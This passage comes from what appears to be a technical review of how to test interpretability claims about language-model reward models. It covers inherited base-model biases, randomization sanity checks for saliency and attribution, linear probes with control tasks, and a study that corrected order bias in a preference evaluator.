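In the invented example, the plausible answer now scores 0.48 and the junk token almost zero. When the researchers applied the formula to the real chat models, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens, with a score of 0.504. "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.386, above only a formatting mark for bold type. They then compared every Llama 3 chat model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 chat model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. Model size therefore doesn't explain the difference between the published reward models.

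As a positive control for this measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score ranked all ten at the top, and authority was the only moral category with a nonzero score.

### How much preference data changes

Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with the same recipe, so differences in recipe can't explain the gap that remained between them. That gap narrowed but didn't close when both models learned from the same Skywork preference pairs. The labels did have an effect, as the words that moved most show. Between step 1,000 and the final step, 9,578, agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "neighbors" and "teachers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "families" and "marriages" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. These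 changes brought the two models closer together, but most of the ranking settled early. By step 4,000, roughly 87% of token pairs in the Llama-based model and 92% in the Gemma-based one were already in their final order (calculated from the reported rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.85).

Further runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. The figure of roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap comes from these runs. That figure doesn't apply to Qwen-based reward models, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. In the Skywork run, the gap between the Qwen-based models and the others seemed, if anything, to widen.

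Even much larger datasets may not erase the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. There was also a large gap between such models from other developers, trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases as well. The study's own training runs used LoRA, so training all the weights might erase more of the difference.

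This case also shows a weakness of the random-head model. Each random head is as likely as its opposite, so half of them would put "Love" above "Freedom". A reward model that consistently puts "Freedom" first could stand out from the random heads, and a researcher might attribute this ranking to the human choices. Those choices probably did help determine the trained head's direction, but the same choices led to a different ranking when the backbone was Gemma. For claims about which answers score higher, a researcher should therefore also check the base model's own word probabilities or use the same pairs to train a second reward model from another base.

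### A preference for the base model's own text

The base model also influences how a reward model scores full-length responses. *RewardBench 2* collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true of Llama and Tulu. Because the reward models judged the same responses, differences in writing quality between the eight language models don't explain this. The effect was small but statistically significant.

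Preference data could produce the same effect if they favoured one model's style. The benchmark study therefore grouped the reward models by training data. Those trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on Skywork data did. But within each group, reward models still favoured text from their own base. Both the base model and the preference data contribute, and anyone studying only Tulu-based reward models could easily have credited the whole effect to one of them.

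Reward models also inherit abilities from the models they are built on. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B and trained on the combined preference data picked the correct answer to 71.6% of the benchmark's mathematics questions, where guessing gives 25%. One based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same data scored 61.7%, and even a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters scored only 69.9%. A researcher who found a feature for correct mathematics inside the Qwen-based reward model would therefore have good reason to look for it in Qwen first.

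### Probes before and after preference training

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes to tell chosen from rejected responses in three public preference datasets. They probed pretrained language models and the same models after preference training. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the probes ordered correctly in each case. Guessing gives 50%, and the averages are calculated from the other rows.

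| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 77.7 → 79.4 | 62.6 → 62.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 62.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 75.3 → 76.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 |
| Average | 59.1 → 59.4 | 77.3 → 78.7 | 61.6 → 61.7 |

Preference training added 1.4 points on Nectar and almost nothing on the other two datasets. No single change exceeded the measurement uncertainty. On Nectar, where the probes worked best, the pretrained models already supplied about 95% of the probes' advantage over guessing. The people who labelled HH-RLHF agreed with one another only about 63% of the time, so the low figures for that dataset don't mean that the probes failed.

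The pretraining data might have included the labelled datasets. To test this, Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the analysis with Llama 2, released four months before Nectar, and the probe still reached 78.3%. They also shuffled the chosen and rejected labels in their plots of the activations, and the two groups became indistinguishable. This shows that the separation depends on the labels, but the probe could still be detecting something other than quality, such as length, and the errors on Nectar did involve responses of different lengths.

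The apparent contribution of preference training depends on the measure. After fine-tuning and preference training, the distance between the average activations for chosen and rejected responses grew by up to 40%, but probe accuracy barely changed. Distances can grow simply because the activations get larger, so reporting only the distance could overstate what the model had learned.

Some kinds of preference training do raise probe accuracy considerably. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) probed three chat models on UltraFeedback before and after training them with six methods. Before training, probe accuracy was 76.6%, 84.4% and 89.0%. Two methods, KTO and GRPO, raised it by 5 to 16 points, and KTO took the best model to 97.0%. SimPO and PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, changed it by at most 0.3 points. DPO and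 ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 points in two of the models and left the third almost unchanged.

These starting points are much higher than those Galatolo and Beloucif reported on the same dataset, partly because the probe designs differ and perhaps also because the starting models were already chatbots. Some of KTO's gain could come from the probing pairs themselves, because Sinha and colleagues drew them from the version of UltraFeedback that matched each training method. Still, the results rule out the general claim that preference training adds nothing, so its effect has to be measured for each model and method.

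Preference training can remove information. Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama models on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many populations. They found that a pretrained model separated chosen from rejected responses, but that the separation was much weaker or gone in the standard chat version. They suggest that training on one set of preferences makes a model worse at recognizing others.

Both probing studies used preference-trained language models, which generate text and have no reward head. The evidence for reward models themselves is less direct. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones and penalized them for moving their activations away from the pretrained model's. In one Llama experiment, the penalized model was 8.2 points more accurate than its smaller teacher on an unfamiliar preference dataset,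 compared with 1.5 points without the penalty. This suggests that the pretrained activations already held something useful for judging preferences. But in one of the Qwen experiments, the penalized model did worse than its teacher on the unfamiliar data.

### What an inherited preference means for a claim

For people who use a reward model, it doesn't matter whether a bias was inherited from the pretrained model. An inherited bias is still a real property of the reward model, and a chatbot will follow it as readily as any other bias.

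The choice of base model can matter more to users than benchmark accuracy. *RewardBench 2* trained a Tulu chatbot against 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised that average to 60.2, while a Llama-based one with a score of 72.9 raised it only to 54.5. Nobody has shown that the preference for familiar text causes this difference.

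Comparison with the base model can refute the claim that preference training created a structure, if the base model has that structure to the same degree. The structure's survival through training doesn't show that the human choices supported it, since the preference pairs may have contained nothing that would change it.

The wording of a claim should reflect which comparison it has passed:

- **"Present in the reward model"** is justified when the analysis finds the structure in the reward model and does not find it equally in a re-initialized one. The phrase leaves open whether it came from pretraining or from preference training.
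- **"Strengthened by preference training"** requires a measured increase over the exact checkpoint from which that training started, and the size of the increase should be part of the claim.
- **"Learned from preferences"** requires that increase and a comparison with a label-shuffled model, because training on arbitrary labels can change a network too.

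## Testing attribution: which inputs and layers carry the reward

Researchers tested attributions against randomized networks before they tested any other kind of finding this way. Most of this work is on image and text classifiers. The published attributions for reward models, to pixels and to layers, have not yet been tested this way. The classifier work shows which mistakes such a test must avoid, above all discarding the sign of an attribution.

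### The original tests on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that produce saliency maps, which show how much each pixel mattered to a classifier's output. They used Inception v3, a large network that recognizes objects in ImageNet photographs, and two small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In Inception v3, they ran the cascading randomization over 17 blocks and made a new map after each step. Drawing the new weights from a normal or a uniform distribution gave the same results.

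Four measures compared the maps. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by importance, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness and contrast in small patches, and the fourth correlates edge directions in the two maps.

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's, also failed.

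The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After several blocks were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying the gradient by the input also kept the absolute correlation high while the signed one fell, as in the earlier two-input example, where new weights reversed the large term's sign but left it the largest in absolute value.

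The small networks trained on shuffled labels behaved similarly. Maps from the gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. With integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see, because the method multiplies gradients by the input and the background pixels in MNIST are zero.

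In a reward model, the sign of an attribution shows whether a word or layer raises or lowers the score. Ranking attributions by absolute size discards the sign, which is the part that depends most on what the model learned.

### Objections and repairs

Whether a method passes also depends on the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains a digit and nothing else. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network, which responds to whatever is in the picture, may highlight it as well. The two maps then agree even if the method describes both networks correctly. In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on a map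 as an average over tasks:

effect(x) = Σ over tasks t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the saliency map for picture x, M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the picture belongs to task t. The 2018 experiments used only ordinary tasks, where the object that determines the label is usually the only one in the picture.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of each picture matters to the answer. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. For another task, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a pretrained network to name only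 the object from one group of classes. The map for the fine-tuned network covered the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the pretrained network without fine-tuning covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomization test in 2018 but passed this version, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

If the two responses in a preference pair differ in a single sentence, almost any attribution method will trace the score difference to that sentence, whatever the reward model's weights are. Pairs that differ in several ways make a harder test. A researcher could take pairs in which one answer is longer and the other more polite, train one reward model on labels that favour length and another on labels that favour politeness, and check that the attributions differ.

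In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object that these checks give noise the best scores. They proved that among maps whose expected covariance is not negative, expected structural similarity is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random numbers would pass perfectly. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, which helps to explain why it does well on these checks. When they instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the classifier's output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient.

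Their second objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, so a correct map will leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. ResNet-34 has skip connections that carry activations past each layer, much as a transformer's residual stream does. Re-initializing one of its late layers left the 1,000 class outputs strongly correlated with the originals, and the map correctly hardly changed either. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

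*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomization, instead of comparing two maps. The reasoning is that a trained network relies on a few regions, while a random one spreads its response widely. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to measure how evenly the attribution is spread over the words of a response.

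*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) still used the original test, shuffling weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. Eleven of its twelve signed rank correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but one was 0.92 after a single layer was shuffled. The method could be at fault, or that layer may matter little to the output. Recording how much the output changed would help distinguish these explanations.

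### From pictures to words

Reward models mostly take text as input, and results for images don't directly apply to them. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, applied integrated gradients to Inception and to BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Removing the multiplication by the input nearly halved the structural similarity between the image maps before and after randomization, but made little difference for text. The text attributions changed as soon as the classification layer was randomized, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was near zero.

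This is because each token enters the network as a vector of several hundred numbers, and integrated gradients assigns a value to each number. The researchers added these values to get one score per token. Positive and negative values largely cancelled, so little of the input's own pattern survived. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested whether attributions correctly predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the image network, randomization made these predictions much worse, but the researchers note that this depends on how the new weights are drawn, and they used only Xavier initialization.

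Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, came closest to the test a reward model needs. They took trained text classifiers, kept the underlying language model and re-initialized only the classification layers on top. They then compared the quarter of tokens that each attribution method ranked as most important before and after this change. For reference, they also compared pairs of fully trained classifiers whose classification layers had started from different random values and which agreed on 88 to 98% of their predictions. The table gives the percentage of tokens on either list that were on both, averaged over four datasets and four language models.

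| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two lists drawn at random would overlap by about 14% (calculated, not reported in the study). The gradient's rankings for a trained classifier match those for a classifier with an untrained head as closely as they match those for its trained counterpart. Only SHAP, which leaves tokens out in many combinations, clearly separates the two cases.

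Whether a method keeps the sign of its values probably explains much of this. For the gradient methods, Zafar and colleagues reduced each token's vector of values to its length, which is never negative, while SHAP gives a signed number. Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the sign when they added up the values of integrated gradients, and their attributions did change when the classification layer was random. But when Zafar and colleagues tried a signed version of the gradient scores, it was usually worse at finding the tokens that decide the classifier's prediction.

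For integrated gradients, the attributions of a trained classifier and a randomized one overlap by 50%, but those of two equally good trained classifiers overlap by only 56%. Most of the change therefore comes from differences that have nothing to do with training. Without the second comparison, the 50% overlap would look like a substantial change. A researcher studying a reward model should likewise train a second one from a different random head, and check whether the randomized model differs from the first by more than the second trained model does.

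Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT with an untrained head, classifying film reviews, this took 26% of the tokens in SHAP's order and 49% in a random order. SHAP had correctly identified what drove the output of a classifier that had learned nothing about sentiment. Similarly, if deleting the highest-ranked words from a response lowers its reward, the attribution describes the reward model accurately, but this doesn't show that training caused the model to reward those words.

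Later studies found clearer differences between trained and untrained classifiers. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that attributions based on attention weights had overlaps mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for two trained classifiers and between 0.12 and 0.28 for a trained and an untrained one. *More Than Words* (2021) attributed the output to whole sentences instead of tokens. In 10 of 12 cases, SHAP attributions to sentences distinguished a trained from an untrained classifier better than attributions to tokens did, so sentences are a reasonable unit for the long responses reward models score.

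### Learned rewards in games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied attribution to networks that predict the reward in simple games. They believed they were the first to use neural network interpretability methods on reward functions. They trained the networks by regression on the games' true rewards, so the results concern learned rewards but not learned human preferences.

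They ran no randomized comparison of their own. For the gradient method, they cited the 2018 finding that its maps "pass basic sanity checks". That finding is about the method applied to image classifiers, and it can't show whether a particular map of a reward network reflects training. They tested their maps by changing the input and watching the predicted reward.

In Michaud and colleagues' first environment, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block, which is at the top left or the bottom right. The network receives the states before and after each move, and the true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal. Computing this correctly requires the earlier state, because the agent hides the goal once it stands on it. But the gradient was large almost only for the later state. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, returning 0 if a goal is visible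 after the move and 1 otherwise. They then built transitions that never occur in the game. The network returned almost 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal on the grid, and almost 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached one of two goals. With many goals on the grid, it returned a negative number.

For the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, the researchers used occlusion, blurring one region of the screen at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes in the same frame as the reward arrives, while Breakout's changes one frame later. When they removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

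The tests with altered inputs show what these networks compute. A network with random weights would be very unlikely to match three specific predictions about unusual grids. Removing the score display would change a random network's output too, since any visible region affects it, but that network's predictions were never accurate. The evidence for learning is that the trained network predicted the reward well until the display was removed.

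It is less clear what the maps themselves contributed. Blurring alters sharp, bright shapes such as digits more than plain water, so a random network might also have highlighted the score display. The Breakout map is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because it highlighted the ball most strongly even though Breakout also has a score display. Occlusion maps from a random network, and from one trained on rewards shuffled among the frames, would show how much of each map comes from the picture. On the grid, a random network that treats the two states alike should have gradients of about the same size for both, so it probably wouldn't reproduce the strong weighting toward the later state.

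Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested the same blurring method on game-playing agents. They randomized the layers from the output down and compared maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. The blurring maps depended little on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black patches hardly helped. The maps depended much more strongly on the learned weights when they measured the change only for the action the agent chose, instead of adding up the changes for all actions.

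A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the activations just before the output layer. An output with weight vector w changes by w·Δh, and the method squares these changes and adds them up over all actions. With random weights, each squared change is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh. As the number of outputs grows, the sum gets closer to being proportional to that squared length, so the map shows which blurs change the activations most, regardless of the output weights. A reward network with a single output avoids the summing, but squaring still discards the sign, so a researcher should record the signed change in reward.

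A region with a high attribution may also matter little for training. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards and compared them with policies trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, the most salient feature was the display. With the display on screen, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, 41% of what the policy trained on the true reward earned. With the display removed, it earned 540 points, 58% of what the true-reward policy earned under the same condition, so its relative performance did not fall.

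### Layers in two language reward models

The most detailed published attribution study of language reward models is Nadaf's, which covers Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, two open models with 32 layers each. ArmoRM computes 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. No single vector w_r describes this combination for every prompt, so Nadaf used the average of the 19 score directions. The study used 695 pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

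For each pair in three of these categories, Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of their term in the score. In each category, the last MLP ranked in the top ten for at least 198 of 200 pairs in Skywork and at least 192 of 200 in ArmoRM. In Skywork, the two MLPs before it ranked in the top ten nearly as often. Nadaf concludes that, as far as attribution can show, the reward signal of both models is in the last three MLPs.

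To find out where a preference forms, Nadaf projected the residual stream onto w_r after every layer and recorded the first layer at which the difference between the two responses reached half its final value. This happened on average at 0.90 to 0.93 of the network's depth in Skywork and at 0.64 to 0.78 in ArmoRM, where it varied much more from pair to pair. On one representative pair per category, the two models' curves correlated at 0.81 to 0.85.

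Nadaf also checked attribution against activation patching, taking the replacement activations from the rejected response. The two rankings should agree if attribution identifies the components that matter causally, but their mean rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each mean covers three pairs, one from each category, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, attribution ranked the last MLP highest, while patching ranked the first MLP highest, with an effect of 30.31 reward units, and showed almost no effect for the late MLPs.

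Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate when a late component is replaced. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalization step and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token with the output from the other response should change the score by roughly the 5.60 units that attribution assigns to it. According to the paper's appendix, the software copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops at the end of the shorter one. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its own activation. The reward head reads only that token, so in that case patching the last MLP has no effect in any network.

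The large effects of early layers have an equally general explanation. Copying position by position gives each word the early-layer output of an unrelated word from the other response, which disrupts everything computed afterwards. The effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average score difference of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, so the patch did far more than remove a preference. The same pattern would probably appear in a base model with a random head. Aligning the two responses at their last tokens and patching both models would show how much of the disagreement is specific to reward models.

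The paper's appendices describe the software, its five extensions and the settings for reproducing the results, but include no run on a random, untrained or label-shuffled model. According to the reproducibility section, no analysis modified any model weights. The paper also doesn't report the lengths of the vectors that the components add to the residual stream, and a random head would rank components largely by those lengths.

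### What a random head would produce

Suppose a component adds the vector v to the residual stream at the last token, and the entries of the reward head w are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The component's term w·v then has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Its average absolute size is

E|w·v| = σ‖v‖ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 · σ‖v‖

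With an untrained head, a vector three times as long therefore produces a term three times as large on average. The same holds for score differences if v is the component's output for the chosen response minus its output for the rejected one.

For two components whose vectors are at right angles, with one vector k times as long as the other, the longer one gets the larger term with probability

P = (2/π) · arctan(k)

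To see why, we can divide each term by its standard deviation and plot the two results as a point. If the vectors are at right angles, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the longer vector's term is larger in absolute value over arctan(k) of the 90 degrees in each quadrant. If the vectors aren't at right angles, this happens even more often. With k = 3, for example, increasing the cosine between them from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.82. Binder and colleagues proved a related theorem that large inputs to a single neuron with random weights usually still contribute more than small ones.

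Nadaf measured whether a component ranked in the top ten, which is easier than ranking first. The table's last column gives the approximate probability that one component reaches the top ten of 65 if the other 64 have vectors of equal length, all at right angles. These figures are calculated for that simplified case, not measured in a model.

| Length relative to the others | Beats a given other component | Reaches the top ten of 65 |
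|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

How much a top-ten rank in 199 of 200 pairs counts as evidence depends on how similar the last MLP's vectors are from pair to pair, because all the pairs share one reward head. A late MLP may write in much the same direction for every response, so that a single draw of the head decides nearly all the pairs at once. If its vector were ten times as long as the others, almost nine random heads in ten would then put it in the top ten almost every time. If every pair were instead a fresh draw, the vector would have to be about 30 times as long as the others to reach the top ten for 192 pairs, and more than 200 times as long for 199, so length alone would be an unlikely explanation.

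A random head could also produce a late formation depth. For Skywork, a depth of 0.90 means about the last three layers supply half of the final difference. If the difference between the two responses' residual streams doubles in length over those layers, its projection onto a typical random head will roughly double too, and preference will seem to form at the same depth.

ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths may come partly from how depth is measured. The four categories fall in the same order by depth as by the size of the final score difference, from correctness (0.64, with a difference of 0.02) to safety (0.78, with a difference of 0.10). When the final difference is small, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can easily reach half of it. The averaged direction also makes the measure less reliable, since ArmoRM doesn't use it to compute its actual score. Four categories are too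 few to confirm this explanation, and the pattern doesn't appear in Skywork.

The correlations between the two models' curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two curves that mostly rise will correlate. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the line y = x and the curve y = x⁴ have a correlation of 0.87, slightly above Nadaf's values, even though the line reaches half its height at x = 0.50 and the curve at x = 0.84.

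Vector length could also explain why Skywork's most important components are nearly the same in every category, with top-ten lists that overlap by 0.82 to 1.00. If the ranking follows vector length, and vector length depends mainly on the layer, the lists should change little between categories. ArmoRM's overlaps of 0.43 to 0.67 fit this explanation less well.

### A comparison that would decide

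Nadaf's procedure already produces the data for the first comparison. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, so all 695 pairs take about two hours on one GPU. The researcher stores the vector that each component writes, draws 1,000 random heads with the same length as w_r, and repeats the ranking for each head. The random heads give a distribution for every finding, including how often the last MLP reaches the top ten, how deep the preference forms, and how well two models' curves correlate.

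If 300 of the 1,000 random heads put the last MLP in the top ten for at least 199 pairs, Nadaf's count is weak evidence about the learned head. If only two do, the learned head reads that component in particular. The researcher should also report the cosine between w_r and each component's vector, which removes the effect of length. For a random head with 4,096 entries, this cosine has a standard deviation of 0.016, so a trained head's cosine of 0.10 would be about six standard deviations from zero.

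A signed measure would be even more informative. For each component, the researcher counts the pairs in which its term favours the response people chose. A long vector makes a term large but doesn't make it favour the chosen response, and across many random heads the count averages half of the pairs. If the last MLP favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs and very few random heads produce a count that high, the result reflects preference and not just the size of the term.

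Testing with random heads on the reward model's own backbone can hide a real effect of preference training. Training may have increased the difference between a component's output vectors for chosen and rejected responses, so that even a random head would give that component a large term. Running the same pairs through the base model takes one more pass over the data and shows whether these differences have grown. If the last MLP dominates to the same extent in the base model, its dominance comes from pretraining or the architecture. If its difference has grown, the next step is to compare it with the difference in a model trained on shuffled labels.

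Patching all 64 attention and MLP components takes far longer, about half an hour per pair, or 50 hours for 100 pairs. It makes sense to patch only the components that pass the comparison with random heads, and to use many pairs instead of one per category. It also makes sense to patch the same components in the base model with a random head.

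## Testing probes that read preference from activations

An attribution divides up a score that the reward model produced, whereas a probe is itself trained on thousands of labelled examples. The probe may learn the task from those examples, perhaps using little more than the words in the text, so its accuracy may not come from the reward model's training.

### How a probe succeeds on a random network

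In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the pretrained BERT clearly beat guessing at every layer. They did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer, though the later layers came closest.

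A random network contains no information about whether "dreadful" is a bad word, but it does give "dreadful" a vector of its own. A short calculation shows why that is enough. If a sentence has n words with vectors e₁ to eₙ, a probe with weight vector u reads from their average

u·h = (1/n) · (u·e₁ + u·e₂ + … + u·eₙ)

The probe therefore adds up one value per word. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so some choice of u can assign any values to up to 768 words, provided their vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are. The network gives each word a distinct vector, and the probe learns from the labels which words are good.

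Layers with random weights distort the word vectors but don't erase them, because the residual stream carries each vector past every layer. Reward models are usually probed at the last token, which makes the probe's task harder than averaging over the text would. But attention in a random transformer is usually spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so part of that average reaches the last position.

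The researchers repeated the test with parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and survives the random layers, so the important measure is how much the pretrained model adds.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the real inputs but replaces the answers with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. No language model can have learned these tags in advance. A probe that predicts them in new sentences must have recognized the word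 from its activation and memorized the tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

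Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table shows the results for linear probes, with the control accuracies calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
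| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than a probe on a random network that never learned anything from context. But words are harder to identify from the second layer than from the random network, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something other than word identity. A real difference between a trained and a random network can therefore show up as only a small difference in accuracy.

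The comparison also depends on the task. A probe trained to find the word that each word depends on grammatically was 79.9% accurate on the untrained network and 89.7% accurate on ELMo's first layer. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work in which the trained network's advantage became clear when the probe had fewer training examples.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible model for such a task is a pure memorizer, and because fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a random model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, however, the untrained network had the highest control accuracy, perhaps because it kept trained word vectors. Control accuracy therefore depends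 on the network as well as the probe, so a value measured on one network can't be carried over to another.

A probe for preferences needs a different control task, because the same response rarely appears twice. If each response gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorizes will help with new responses, so every probe will score about 50%. One alternative is to give each word in the vocabulary a random value and mark the response with the higher average value as chosen. A probe that learns this arbitrary rule well could learn a real preference from the words just as easily.

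### A preference probe and its corrections

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probes had to pick which of two replies people preferred, using pairs from HH-RLHF. In the first version, Kirin reported that they did this very well. In the third, from November 2026, Kirin withdraws those results and traces the errors. All figures in the table are percentages.

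| Reader | Version 1 | Version 3 | Fault in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that compares two replies | 95.2 | 64.7 | Preferred reply always came first in testing |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5 | 61.5 | Training and test data shared pairs |
| Linear probe that labels single replies | 21.75 | 54.9 | Training and test data shared pairs |

The neural network, which Kirin calls the evaluator, returns a positive score if it rates the first reply higher. When Kirin reran the original test, with the preferred reply always first, the evaluator scored 94.9%. With the replies swapped, it scored 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs it picked whichever reply came first. Kirin separates the two influences by scoring each pair in both orders. If s(c,r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r,c) the score with the rejected reply first, then

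content part = ½[s(c,r) − s(r,c)]

order part = ½[s(c,r) + s(r,c)]

The order part averaged +1.26. Suppose the content part for some pair is −0.5, meaning the evaluator rates the rejected reply higher. With the chosen reply first, the score is positive (−0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76), so the original test counts the pair as correct. The content part alone has the right sign in 64.7% of pairs.

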